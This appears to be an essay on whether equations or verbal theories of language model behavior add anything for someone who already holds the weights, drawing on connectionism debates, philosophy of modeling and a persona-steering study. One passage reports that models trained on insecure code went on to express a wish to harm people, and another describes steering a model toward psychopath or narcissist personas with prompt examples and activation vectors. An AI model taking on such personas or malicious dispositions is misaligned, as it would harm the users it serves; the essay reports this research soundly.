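# Whether formal theories of language model behavior add anything when the weights are known

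## The objection that the weights leave nothing for a theory to add

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, computes how a given text is likely to continue. Its response to an input depends on its weights, a list of billions of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can compute the response to any input. Researchers nonetheless write theories of how language models behave, and some of these theories are a single line of algebra. The algebra is at best approximately right, while the weights produce the behavior. Anyone who builds or reviews such a theory therefore needs to know whether it adds anything for someone who already has the weights.

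### From weights to text

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. The architecture is the layout of the chain, and the weights set how strongly each part acts on the next. Nobody knows how to choose good weights by hand. Developers start from random ones and, in a stage called pre-training, have the network predict the next word in a great many texts. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of attempts in the trillions. Developers then adjust the weights again, in post-training, so that the model answers as a helpful assistant. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

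The computation that leads from a prompt to a prediction is a forward pass:

1. The software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers.
2. The lists go through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by its own weights, mixes in information from other tokens in the prompt, and passes on new lists.
3. From the final list the network computes one score for every token in its vocabulary.
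4. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score z gets the probability e^z divided by the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one.

*In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (Trott, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "I like my coffee with cream and". A forward pass might give "sugar" a higher probability than "salt", and "salt" a higher probability than "soap".

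The software turns the probabilities into text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the forward pass again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random.

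The architecture, weights and sampling rule together fully specify the model. Anyone who has them and the random numbers used in sampling can reproduce any run of the model.

A full specification of a language model must cover the numerical software as well as the weights. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which one model, given the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The replies differed because computers round when they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits of a sum. On a busy server, that order depends on how many requests the machine is handling at that moment. When the company's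 engineers kept the order the same, all 1,000 replies were identical. Engineers can therefore remove this variation, so it does not support the argument that models are unpredictable in principle.

### Verbal and formal theories

Most theories of language model behavior are stated in ordinary sentences. One simple theory is that the model adopts the persona its prompt suggests. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a much fuller account in *The Persona Selection Model*, in which pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, with whom users then mostly interact. To predict the effect of training a model to give a particular response to an input, they ask what sort of character would respond that way. For example, a character who slips security holes into code is probably malicious in other ways too, which fits experiments in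 which models trained on insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. The account predicts the direction of the change but does not quantify it, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely it explains assistants' behavior.

A formal theory of behavior is a small set of equations or a short program that predicts what a model does from a few named quantities, without running the model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with about eight billion weights, yes-or-no questions about whether it would say particular statements. Each set of 1,000 statements belonged to a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. Before each question, they placed up to 128 examples of answers that fit the persona. With few examples,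 the model rarely gave the persona's answer. As the number of examples grew, the probability of that answer rose slowly, then steeply, and then leveled off, forming an S-shaped curve.

The equation behind the S works in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of its alternative. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, −4 means about 2 percent and +4 about 98 percent. In its simplest form the theory reads:

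log-odds of the persona's answer = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples in the prompt. The term b is the model's tendency before any examples, γ is the weight of the evidence in the examples, and α makes each example count for less than the one before. The remaining term covers activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push its behavior in one direction; m is the strength of the push and a is its effect.

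In an invented example where b is −4, γ is 0.8, α is 0.5 and there is no steering, the chance of the persona's answer is 2 percent with no examples, 8 percent with 4, 50 percent with 25 and 98 percent with 100. Steering worth +2 moves the 50 percent point from 25 examples to about 6. An equation that gives such numbers is easier to refute than the sentence about adopting personas, which doesn't indicate where the 50 percent point lies or how far a given amount of steering will move it.

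On held-out data, the predictions of Bigelow and colleagues correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas. That is a strong result for four fitted numbers, but a narrow one. The held-out data came from the same model and personas at other steering strengths, and the team had picked personas for which the whole S-curve fits within 128 examples. They also had to run the model many times to fit a, b, γ and α.

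### The redundancy objection

A formal theory is more exposed than a verbal one to the charge of being superfluous, because it deals in the same currency as the weights. Both give probabilities for responses, and the weights give the correct ones. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. A model's full specification fixes the probability of every response to every input.
2. A formal theory of the model's behavior makes claims about those probabilities and about nothing else.
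3. Where the theory departs from the full specification, the theory is wrong.
4. Where the theory matches the full specification, it repeats what the full specification already gives.

Conclusion: a person who has the full specification gains nothing from the theory.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Premise 3 resembles a well-known argument in machine learning. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) criticizes fitting a simple model to mimic an opaque one and presenting the mimic as an explanation. It argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is correct 90 percent of the time, a user cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10 percent. The paper recommends using models that people can read from the start, which is not an option for large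 language models today. It also notes that an explanation equal to the model would make the model unnecessary, which is awkward for anyone who uses its reasoning to argue that the theory is unnecessary.

Trott comes closest to stating the whole objection, which he does in order to answer it. He writes that a language model is fundamentally a large matrix of numbers and that, unlike with the human brain, we know exactly what those numbers are, so a reader may wonder why understanding it requires a research field.

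The objection has a strong form and a weak form, and conflating them causes much confusion. The strong form is that a theory adds no knowledge, explanation or ability that the weights lack. The weak form is that a theory may be quicker to use or easier to remember, but adds only this convenience, just as a table of logarithms adds nothing to the definition of a logarithm. The strong form depends on the assumption that having something that determines an answer is the same as having the answer. This is often false. For example, the axioms of geometry determine every theorem, but people still have to prove the theorems. The weak form doesn't need this assumption and is much harder to refute, since its defender can reclassify almost any benefit of a theory as a convenience.

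*AI and World Models* (2026) makes something like the strong form of the objection while arguing that large networks are unsafe. It claims that any theory of such a network would be a vast catalogue of facts about billions of weights, and that the only way to get a prediction from the catalogue would be to run the network on the exact input in question. If that were true of all behavior, every accurate theory would just duplicate the network. But the paper asserts its claim without measuring how far any particular behavior resists a shorter description. The S-shaped curve is already a small piece of evidence against the claim as applied to all behavior.

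### Why the case is unusual

This objection does not arise in meteorology. Forecasters know the physics of air and water well, but they measure the atmosphere only at scattered points and never have its exact state. Economists have neither the exact state of an economy nor equations they trust. Neuroscientists are in a still worse position, because they can record only some of a brain's cells and cannot rerun the same brain from the same moment. In all these fields, a simple theory can be the best account available because the alternatives are also incomplete.

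Researchers who have a language model's weights can study the model directly instead of relying on a theory of it. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies the insides of artificial networks, lists as its first advantage over neuroscience that one can get the responses of all neurons to as many stimuli as one likes. Quanta Magazine compares a full readout of a model to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers do not amount to an explanation. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that the architecture, data, objective and rule for updating the weights are also explicit, so researchers do not have to infer the equations of motion for training from observation. They argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. An objector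 can accept all of this and still prefer running the complex model to using a simpler theory that is slightly wrong.

### What the full specification leaves out

The weights determine how a model responds to an input, but not which inputs it will get. Suppose a company wants to know how often its assistant will give dangerous medical advice next month. The answer is a sum over all possible prompts, in which each term is the share of users who send that prompt multiplied by the probability that the model gives dangerous medical advice in response. The weights determine only that probability. This limits what can be predicted from the weights, but it does little to show that a theory adds anything, because the S-shaped curve also takes the prompt as given.

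The weights also don't include the software around a deployed model: the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, the tools the model can call, and the way the system stores earlier steps. This software can have a very large effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports the model's scores on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8 percent with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published about five weeks earlier, describes a similar jump for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after the company switched on the same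 two features. So a person who has only the weights may badly misjudge what a deployed product does. The objector can fairly reply that the surrounding software is only more code and can be added to the full specification.

The training process is harder to include in the specification. Trott (2026), in *How a model got its weights*, describes a model as the result of extensively training a network that usually starts with random weights. The finished weights do not record why training ended where it did, or what would have happened with different data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call models snapshots of processes that unfold over time, and argue that an account of the process can apply to any model it produces, not just to one set of weights. The objector might enlarge the specification again to include the data, the training code and the random start, and propose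 to answer each such question by retraining, but this would be very expensive for a large model.

Finally, one network's weights do not determine the behavior of any other network, not even one trained by the same developer on the same data from a different random start. This leaves room for a theory that covers many networks, but Biderman and colleagues warn that even high-level findings can change with the random start, so a theory fitted to one model may describe an accident of that model. Premise 2 is the weak point here because it holds only for a theory about one finished network, and many theorists would say that theirs covers more.

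### Who actually has the weights

Most people who study the leading models do not have their weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces access through ChatGPT, the company's API and Amazon's cloud service. Customers can send prompts and read the responses. A full specification of the model exists, but they cannot see it, so their position is much like the meteorologist's. A theory that helps them does not answer the redundancy objection, which is only that a theory adds nothing once the weights are known.

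The fair test is therefore on models whose weights the theorist or reviewer can download and run, as Bigelow and colleagues could with Llama, or inside the companies that hold the closed ones. A theory that earns its place there has to do so by one of three routes:

- Compression: the theory describes the behavior with fewer bits or less computation than the network needs, at a loss of accuracy that its user can state and accept.
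- Generalization: it holds for other models and other training runs, about which one set of weights is silent.
- Human understanding: a person who knows the theory can reason about the model in ways that a person with only the weights cannot.

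## Whether a network that reproduces a behavior is a theory of it

The redundancy objection starts from the premise that a full specification fixes the probability of every response. It draws on a more ambitious idea, that a network that always gives the right answer is already the best theory of its own behavior, so nobody needs to write another. Cognitive scientists argued about a similar idea in the 1980s, when many of them took up connectionism, the practice of training small neural networks to do things that people do, such as pronouncing written words. Some offered the networks as accounts of how people do these things, but others replied that a machine can reproduce an ability without explaining it.

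### A network small enough to work out by hand

Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, describes a network with five units, each of which holds one number, and six weighted connections. Two input units, A and B, feed two middle units, C and D, which feed an output unit, E. With A set to 1 and B set to 0, the arithmetic is:

- C receives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.5.
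- D receives 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.4.
- E receives 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.07. This is above E's threshold of 1, so E switches on.

Green uses the example only to show how such networks calculate, but it is also small enough to have a complete theory. Multiplying out the weights shows that E receives 1.07·A + 0.61·B. If each input is either 0 or 1, E receives 0, 0.61, 1.07 or 1.68, and it switches on only in the two cases where A is 1. The theory "E is on exactly when A is on" is therefore correct in all four cases.

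No single weight contains this theory. Both of B's connections have positive weights, so someone looking at them one at a time would expect B to affect the output, but it never does. The weights also contain detail that doesn't affect the behavior. Lowering the B-to-C weight from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the output the same in all four cases.

Defenders of the redundancy objection are right that, for this network, the theory only repeats what the six weights already give and anyone can derive it from them in a minute. But nobody can derive a theory of a language model by listing the cases, because there are far more possible prompts than anyone could try. The older debate was about what researchers with a working network have before they derive a theory from it.

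### What a working network teaches its owner

McCloskey's *Networks and Theories* (1991) argues that connectionist networks are neither theories of human cognition nor simulations of theories, although they can help researchers develop theories. A simulation is a program that carries out a theory somebody already has. A trained network doesn't fit that description well, because a learning procedure sets its weights and the researcher may not know how those weights perform the task. McCloskey also argues that researchers must be able to analyze a network before they can judge what it implies for a theory. Without that analysis, they can't rule out that the network succeeds because of choices the theory doesn't cover, such as the number of units or the learning algorithm.

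The psychologist Christopher Green developed this complaint in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998) and started a long exchange about it in the electronic journal *Psycoloquy*. He observes that each unobservable entity in an ordinary scientific theory has a particular role. Mendel never saw a gene, but each gene in his theory accounted for a trait. Similarly, a computer model of grammar might contain a rule called ATTACH-NOUN because without it nouns would not attach to noun phrases and the output would be ungrammatical. But there is probably no good explanation for why a trained network contains unit 123, since the network would work about as well without it.

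Green argues that if a network with 326 units matches human performance on some task, the match does not confirm that the mind has 326 of anything, because 325 or 327 units would have done just as well. The network's builder could instead claim only that some network of this general kind is at work in the mind, but Green considers that too weak to be of much scientific value.

Green also imagines a historian who trains a network on the economic conditions, public morale and political ideas that preceded past uprisings. The network learns to give the correct outcome in each case, whether revolution, reform or suppression. The historian can describe the 72 units between its inputs and outputs only as a distributed representation of the situation. Green concludes that the historian has learned very little about revolutions. In his view, a simulation adds to knowledge only if somebody can interpret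 what goes on inside it.

Green thinks connectionists could answer his objection only by treating the units as literal models of neurons. He doubts that many would do so, because typical units behave differently from neurons in several ways. For example, one unit can excite some of its neighbors and inhibit others, but few neurons in the mammalian brain do both.

### Where connectionists located the theory

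In reply to Green, Grainger and Jacobs (1998) point out in *Localist Connectionism Fits the Bill* that his complaint applies only to networks that spread information across many hidden units. They prefer localist networks, in which every unit stands for something definite, such as a letter or a word. This is a good answer for a modeler who can choose the design, but it doesn't help with a language model, because its developers don't assign meanings to its units in advance.

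Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replies more generally that Green was wrong to look for the theory in the network. Scientists put forward theories, and a network is one of the tools they use to work them out. A modeling project produces an article that states and defends claims, and those claims are the theory.

Goldsmith takes part of this argument from Seidenberg, whose *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) presents connectionism as a source of general principles as well as a simulation tool. Seidenberg distinguished descriptive from explanatory theories. A descriptive theory starts from the results of a set of experiments, organizes them, and makes new predictions. An explanatory theory derives the results from a few concepts that have independent support and were not invented for the task.

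His example was a network for reading words aloud that he had built with James McClelland. The theory behind it included the claims that readers have no separate stored entry for each word and that a single process handles regular, irregular and made-up words, where the traditional account had two. Neither claim refers to units or weights. Some of the theory's claims came before the modeling, and others emerged from work with the network.

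Goldsmith also describes a case in which researchers had a working network but still had to find out why it behaved as it did. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder, confuse words that look alike and words that are related in meaning. Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice had built a network that produced both kinds of error when damaged. David Plaut and Shallice then varied how they defined the task, the number and arrangement of the units, the training procedure and the way they evaluated the damaged network. The pattern of errors barely changed. It depended on a property that all the versions shared: during training, the units had learned to settle into stable patterns of activity that corresponded to word meanings.

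That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first network was already the best theory of its own errors. Its weights fully determined those errors, but Plaut and Shallice had to build networks with other designs to learn that those networks would make the same ones.

Goldsmith's reply to Green is persuasive about how connectionists worked, but he concedes McCloskey's main point that the network is not the theory. Green and his critics disagreed about whether connectionists had found worthwhile theories and how much anyone knew about how the networks worked. Nobody in this part of the exchange claimed that knowing a network's weights would settle either question.

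### Rules that a network only approximately follows

A theory made up of general claims will sometimes conflict with the network's arithmetic. Under the third premise of the redundancy objection, the theory is wrong wherever the two conflict. Smolensky (1988) had already proposed a different view of their relationship in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*.

Smolensky distinguishes two levels of description for a system that thinks. Descriptions at the conceptual level use symbols and rules, like those of logic or grammar. Descriptions at the subconceptual level use only many simple units that influence one another through weights. A positive weight between two units works as a soft constraint. If one unit is active, that favors the other being active too, but other units can outweigh it. A network that satisfies many soft constraints at once can seem, at the conceptual level, to be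 applying hard rules. It isn't applying them, so its behavior will typically depart from them in places.

On this view, a rule can describe a system well even if the system sometimes breaks it, and a lower-level account explains the exceptions. Smolensky compares such explanations to those in the physical sciences. He presents the view as a set of hypotheses, and he warns in the same article that connectionist networks are hard to analyze for the high-level properties these descriptions need.

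The view could also protect a bad theory, because the theory's defenders can blame every failed prediction on the messiness of the lower level. This excuse is hard to check with human subjects, but when a network's weights are available, a critic can compute how far the rule's prediction is from the network's output on any input and see whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Language models as theories of language

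Large language models, which are much better at the task than earlier networks, revived the dispute in linguistics. *Modelling Language using Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2024) quotes the computational linguist Marco Baroni, who claimed in 2022 that an untrained network architecture is a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars. In his view, training on English turns the architecture into a grammar of English, so the trained weights are themselves a theory that predicts whether an idealized speaker would accept a given sentence. Steven Piantadosi, who also treats language models as linguistic theories, argued in 2023 that their success allows linguists to reject the generative tradition, which describes languages with formal rules.

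Grindrod accepts that language models predict a good deal. For instance, the probability that a model gives to the next word is a good guide to how surprising human readers find it. But a theory should also explain why something happens, and Grindrod doubts that language models explain much. Grindrod proposes instead that a language model is a scientific model, a structure that researchers study as a proxy for something else. On this view, it represents a public language, the one that a community shares, and linguists still have to construct the theory.

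Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, also reject the idea that language models replace linguistic theory. They call the models "model systems" that researchers can use to study how a learner acquires linguistic structure. One of their examples shows how little a correct probability may reveal. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2^−49 and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2^−55, which is 64 times lower because the words are rarer. Anyone with GPT-2's weights can compute both numbers exactly, but a person who took them as a measure of grammar would conclude that the model has not learned any.

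Linguists get a better answer by comparing sentences that differ in one respect. They give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Both verbs follow the same context, so the plausibility of the sentence cannot explain the difference. Linguists can also test singular subjects to control for how common each verb is. GPT-2 favors the correct verb in nearly all sentences of this type.

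The weights supply every number in this test, but the choice of which two to compare comes from a theory of subject–verb agreement. The example is good evidence that a person with the weights can still need a theory, though this theory is about English and predates the model. The example doesn't show that linguists need a separate theory of GPT-2.

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries, which Futrell and Mahowald answered in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). They maintain that anyone who wants to understand how language works in a network must in practice use the concepts of linguistic theory or reinvent them. They contrast this with the pessimism they find among AI researchers. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, for example, wrote in 2025 that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp.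 Linguistics is a reasonable counterexample to the most general form of this pessimism, because the brain is also a vast and untidy system and linguists have found compact descriptions of much that it does with language. But there may not be equally compact descriptions of the rest of a language model's behavior.

Some commentators reject even the modest claim that language models are model systems. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call language models useless for linguistics. They describe the models as probabilistic and needing vast amounts of data to analyze strings of words, whereas human language depends on a mental system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a probabilistic system trained on strings can still learn hierarchical structure, and that experiments on the internal workings of language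 models have found some.

In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) makes a more careful objection. He defines a scientific model as something that embodies a theory and whose parts correspond to parts of the thing it represents. He finds no good case that language models correspond to people in this way at any of the three levels cognitive scientists usually use to describe a mind.

To show why good performance is not enough, Resnik imagines two aliens who arrive on Earth, read nearly everything ever written within a year, become superb conversationalists and let scientists probe their brains freely. He sees no reason to expect the mechanisms inside to match ours. Sharks and dolphins both hunt prey, for example, but sharks detect it by electric fields and dolphins by echoes. Futrell and Mahowald like the comparison but conclude that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks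 whose brains they could examine, even if the mechanisms differed. Resnik does recommend using language models as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is.

### When the network is the thing to be explained

In all these disputes the network is used as a model of something else, either a human mind or a public language. A theory of language model behavior is about the network itself. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also makes the network the subject. It takes the levels of description that cognitive scientists devised for minds and applies them to language models.

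A language model's weights match its behavior perfectly because the behavior is whatever the weights produce. A network with random, untrained weights would match its own behavior just as well. If a network predicted every choice a person made, that would be an astonishing discovery about people, but a language model's match with its own weights is not a discovery and can't be evidence that anyone has a good theory.

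Many of the older criticisms also stop applying when the question is how a language model itself behaves. It doesn't matter that artificial units differ from neurons, or that GPT-3 learned from about 500 billion tokens while a child hears far fewer. Resnik's aliens aren't a problem either, because they are now what the scientists want to know about. This helps the objector, because critics can no longer say, as they could about connectionist models, that the network is the wrong system to study.

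Green's complaint about unit 123 applies only in part to Llama, the open model that Bigelow and colleagues studied. He asked what justified postulating the unit. Nobody postulates Llama's units, because they are in the file, and they are more certain to exist than Mendel's genes were before the discovery of DNA. But a unit can exist without a given behavior depending on it. In the five-unit network, the weight from B to C was real, and its exact value made no difference. A complete list of a language model's weights doesn't directly show which features of the model matter for its answers to medical questions.

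The historian would be in a similar position if he studied his network instead of revolutions. He can compute its output for any input, but to tell a colleague whether it relies more on the economy or on morale, he has to run experiments on it or analyze its weights, and then state what he found in terms of those two quantities. That statement would be a small theory of the network. The weights already determine the answer, just as the six weights in Green's example determine that B makes no difference, but the historian still has to work it out.

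Futrell and Mahowald report another criticism, that neural networks resemble epicycles, the circles upon circles with which Ptolemy described the motions of the planets. Enough epicycles can approximate any path, so a good fit doesn't show how planets move. When the subject is a language model, this criticism applies to formal theories, because an equation with enough adjustable numbers will fit the behavior of any model. The close fit of Bigelow and colleagues' S-shaped curve would count for much less if their equation had forty such numbers instead of four. The criticism doesn't apply to the model's weights as an account of the model, because nobody fitted them to its behavior after the fact.

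Under Seidenberg's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories, the four numbers fitted to Llama are descriptive. The idea that examples in a prompt act like evidence, each adding a little less to the log-odds than the one before, could be part of an explanatory theory, but it would need support from tasks other than the one it came from.

Resnik's requirement can also be applied to the theory. A critic might ask whether anything inside Llama corresponds to γ, the number that stands for the weight of the evidence. Futrell and Mahowald would not insist on a counterpart. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people believe the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. Probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to such a belief, but we predict what people will do by attributing beliefs to them. By the same reasoning,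 a theory of a language model can be useful even if its quantities match no single part of the network. Finding a match would strengthen the theory, and researchers who have the weights can look for one. Raphaël Millière, another commentator, hopes that such work will reveal which algorithms language models use, but Futrell and Mahowald expect the answers to be less clean.

Goldsmith's point that only scientists put forward theories also holds after the switch, but it matters less than it seems to. If a theory is by definition a set of claims that somebody states and defends, then weights cannot be a theory, however useful they are. The objector can stop calling the weights a theory and keep most of the objection. Smolensky lists three advantages of knowledge that scientists express in formal language: many people have access to it, different people can reliably check the conclusions, and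 beginners can use it without much experience of the subject. A downloadable file of weights does fairly well on all three. Anyone can get it, two people who run it with the same software and settings can get the same result, and running it takes no knowledge of linguistics or psychology. To show that an equation is also worth having, a theorist must name something people want to do that they can do better with the equation than with the file.

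## Deciding what the theory is for

Whether a formal theory adds anything to the weights depends on what the theory is for. Scientists who build models have long argued about this, often by imagining a model that leaves nothing out.

### Cats, maps and simulated firms

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener considered such a model in *The Role of Models in Science* (1945). They distinguished formal models, which consist of symbols, from material models, which are physical stand-ins for other physical things, as a laboratory animal is for a patient. A material model improves as it becomes more like the original, so, they wrote, "The best material model for a cat is another, or preferably the same cat." Biologists still quote the line, and BioMed Central's *How to model a cat and how not* (2014) uses it to introduce a review of mathematical modeling. Rosenblueth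 and Wiener meant that anyone who could grasp a perfect model as a whole could also grasp the original and wouldn't need the model.

A downloaded copy of an open model such as Llama is in effect the model itself, and for some purposes, such as finding out why that model fails at a task, there is nothing better to study. But examining one model, however thoroughly, can't show what is true of language models in general, just as a vet can't learn what dose of a drug is safe for cats by examining one cat.

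Lewis Carroll, whom Rosenblueth and Wiener cite, had made a similar joke about maps. In *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), a visitor describes a country whose mapmakers made larger and larger maps until they reached a scale of a mile to the mile. The farmers objected that the map would shut out the sunlight, so people there now use the country as its own map, which does nearly as well. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "On Exactitude in Science" (1946), an empire makes a map of its own size, and later generations find it useless and abandon it to the weather.

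The comparison slightly overstates the need for theory, because a network is far easier to use than a map the size of an empire. Anyone with the right computer can send Llama thousands of prompts in an afternoon. But a traveler who wants the shortest road to the coast needs a map that leaves out nearly everything except the roads, and a file of weights leaves out nothing. Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, argues that all models have one function, to replace their targets, but that people want the replacement for different purposes.

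A related difficulty is Bonini's paradox, named after Charles Bonini, who simulated a business firm on a computer in the early 1960s. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as hard to understand as the system itself. This matters only to people who want to understand the system. An engineer who just needs the correct output for a given input loses nothing from a more complete model.

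In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins imagined a model that includes everything that affects a population of animals, and gave three reasons why it would fail. It would have too many quantities to measure, some of which would each take a lifetime. Its equations would be too hard for any computer to solve. Even if they were solved, the solution would be a combination of sums and products that meant nothing to a human reader. The first two problems don't arise for language models, because the quantities are stored in a file and computers evaluate the equations every time someone uses the model, but the third applies in full.

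Levins concluded that modelers can't maximize generality, realism and precision at once, and must decide which to give up. Fisheries biologists gave up generality to get accurate numbers for particular stocks of fish. Others used simple equations for predators and prey that were general and exact but left out most of what real animals do. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only whether a quantity would rise or fall.

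Llama's weights are like the fisheries models in that they describe one case with perfect realism and precision but don't cover others. The persona account of Marks and colleagues covers many assistants but gives no numbers. The S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues gives numbers but leaves out nearly everything inside the network, which is worthwhile only if the curve holds for more than one network or somebody needs its simplicity. Levins's trade-off also doesn't always hold. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack objected in 1993 that adding a term to a model can make it both more general and more realistic. So a theorist can't excuse an inaccurate theory just by citing Levins, and has to show what the theory gained by being inaccurate.

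### Purposes other than prediction

The redundancy objection rests on judging a theory only by its predictions, and no theory can predict a network's output better than the network's own weights. In *Why Model?* (2008), Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies, listed sixteen reasons to model other than prediction. One is explanation. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, though geologists can't use it to predict when and where the next one will strike. Others include guiding data collection, setting plausible bounds on an outcome, raising new questions and training practitioners.

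Some of these purposes remain more useful than others when the weights are fully known. Bounding an outcome is still useful, because nobody can run a model on every prompt. Guiding data collection is too, because a researcher who can easily record any activation on any prompt still has to choose which ones to look at. The S-shaped curve gives a reason to concentrate on prompts near the 50 percent point, where one more example changes the answer most. Training practitioners is a weaker reason to have a theory, since people can also learn a good deal about a model by using it.

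Epstein also argued that everyone uses models. A person who imagines how an epidemic will spread is using one, but its assumptions are hidden, so nobody can check them. The same is true of an engineer who has the weights and picks forty prompts to test, because that choice depends on some belief about which differences between prompts matter.

The philosopher Wendy Parker developed the most useful version of this idea in *Model Evaluation* (2020), arguing that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose. A climate model may be adequate for estimating the rise in global average temperature but useless for estimating rainfall in one valley. Adequacy depends on who will use the model, by what method and in what circumstances, as well as on how well the model fits its target. A perfectly accurate model is therefore inadequate for a user who can't get an answer from it in time.

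This weakens the fallback version of the redundancy objection, which holds that a theory adds only convenience. If a particular user can't do a particular job without that convenience, it is part of what makes the theory adequate. The objector may be right that convenience is not knowledge, but that gives the user no reason to do without the theory.

Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) take a similar position in *On the Role of Theory and Modeling in Neuroscience*. They treat theories as tools for solving problems, and judge them by which problems they can solve, how easily people can use them and how good the solutions are. They also warn that scientific problems are often ill defined, because nobody has stated what would count as a solution. This makes it risky to defend a theory by its purpose, since almost any theory is adequate for some purpose chosen afterwards. For example, a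 theorist whose equation predicts badly can later say that it was meant to give insight.

### How much detail an explanation needs

Theorists most often name explanation as their purpose, and philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. *Getting the details just right* (Kinney, 2018) recounts that Brian Weatherson called this the Goldilocks problem, because there should be neither too much detail nor too little. Kinney points out that every science except physics depends on a solution. If physics can in principle describe everything, then biologists and economists are leaving out details, and someone should be able to say why this sometimes makes their explanations better.

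In *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for leaving details out of an explanation. He imagined a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side, and a square peg 15/16 of an inch wide. The peg passes through the square hole. It doesn't pass through the round one because its diagonal, about 1.33 inches, is wider than the hole, and both objects are rigid. Someone who knew the position of every atom in the peg and the board could also deduce this result from the laws of physics. Putnam thought this deduction would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it would bury the few relevant facts among countless irrelevant ones. The geometric explanation also applies to pegs made of wood, steel or any other rigid material.

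Putnam's argument applies directly to language models because it assumes complete knowledge of the lower level. If he is right, a person who has every weight may still lack the best explanation of a behavior. But his example works because rigidity obviously makes the arrangement of the atoms irrelevant. A theorist of language models has to show that most of a network's details are equally irrelevant to the behavior being explained.

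Elliott Sober replied to Putnam in 1999. According to Ross, in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective*, Sober found no convincing reason to rank higher-level explanations above lower-level ones, and thought that the choice depends on how much detail scientists want, which is a matter of taste. On this view, a theory of a language model is neither a better nor a worse explanation than an account in terms of weights. Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argues that people prefer higher-level explanations when these are more informative, which is only sometimes the case. The geometry of the peg is informative because it rules out any rigid peg of that size ever going through that hole. By the same standard, an equation that fits one network on one kind of question may be less informative than a careful study of that network's weights.

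Other philosophers, such as Kaplan and Craver (2011) in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if there is a plausible mapping between elements of the model and elements of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. Otherwise the model only redescribes it. In one of their examples, people wag their two index fingers in alternation, and as they speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving in mirror symmetry. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz equation describes the switch well, but its variables are how fast the fingers move and how far out of step they are, and neither is a part of the nervous system.

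The S-shaped curve looks much like this, because an observer can see both of its main variables, the number of examples and the probability of an answer, from outside the network. One term, m, does meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because it measures the steering that the researchers apply inside the network. The evidence weight γ has no known counterpart there.

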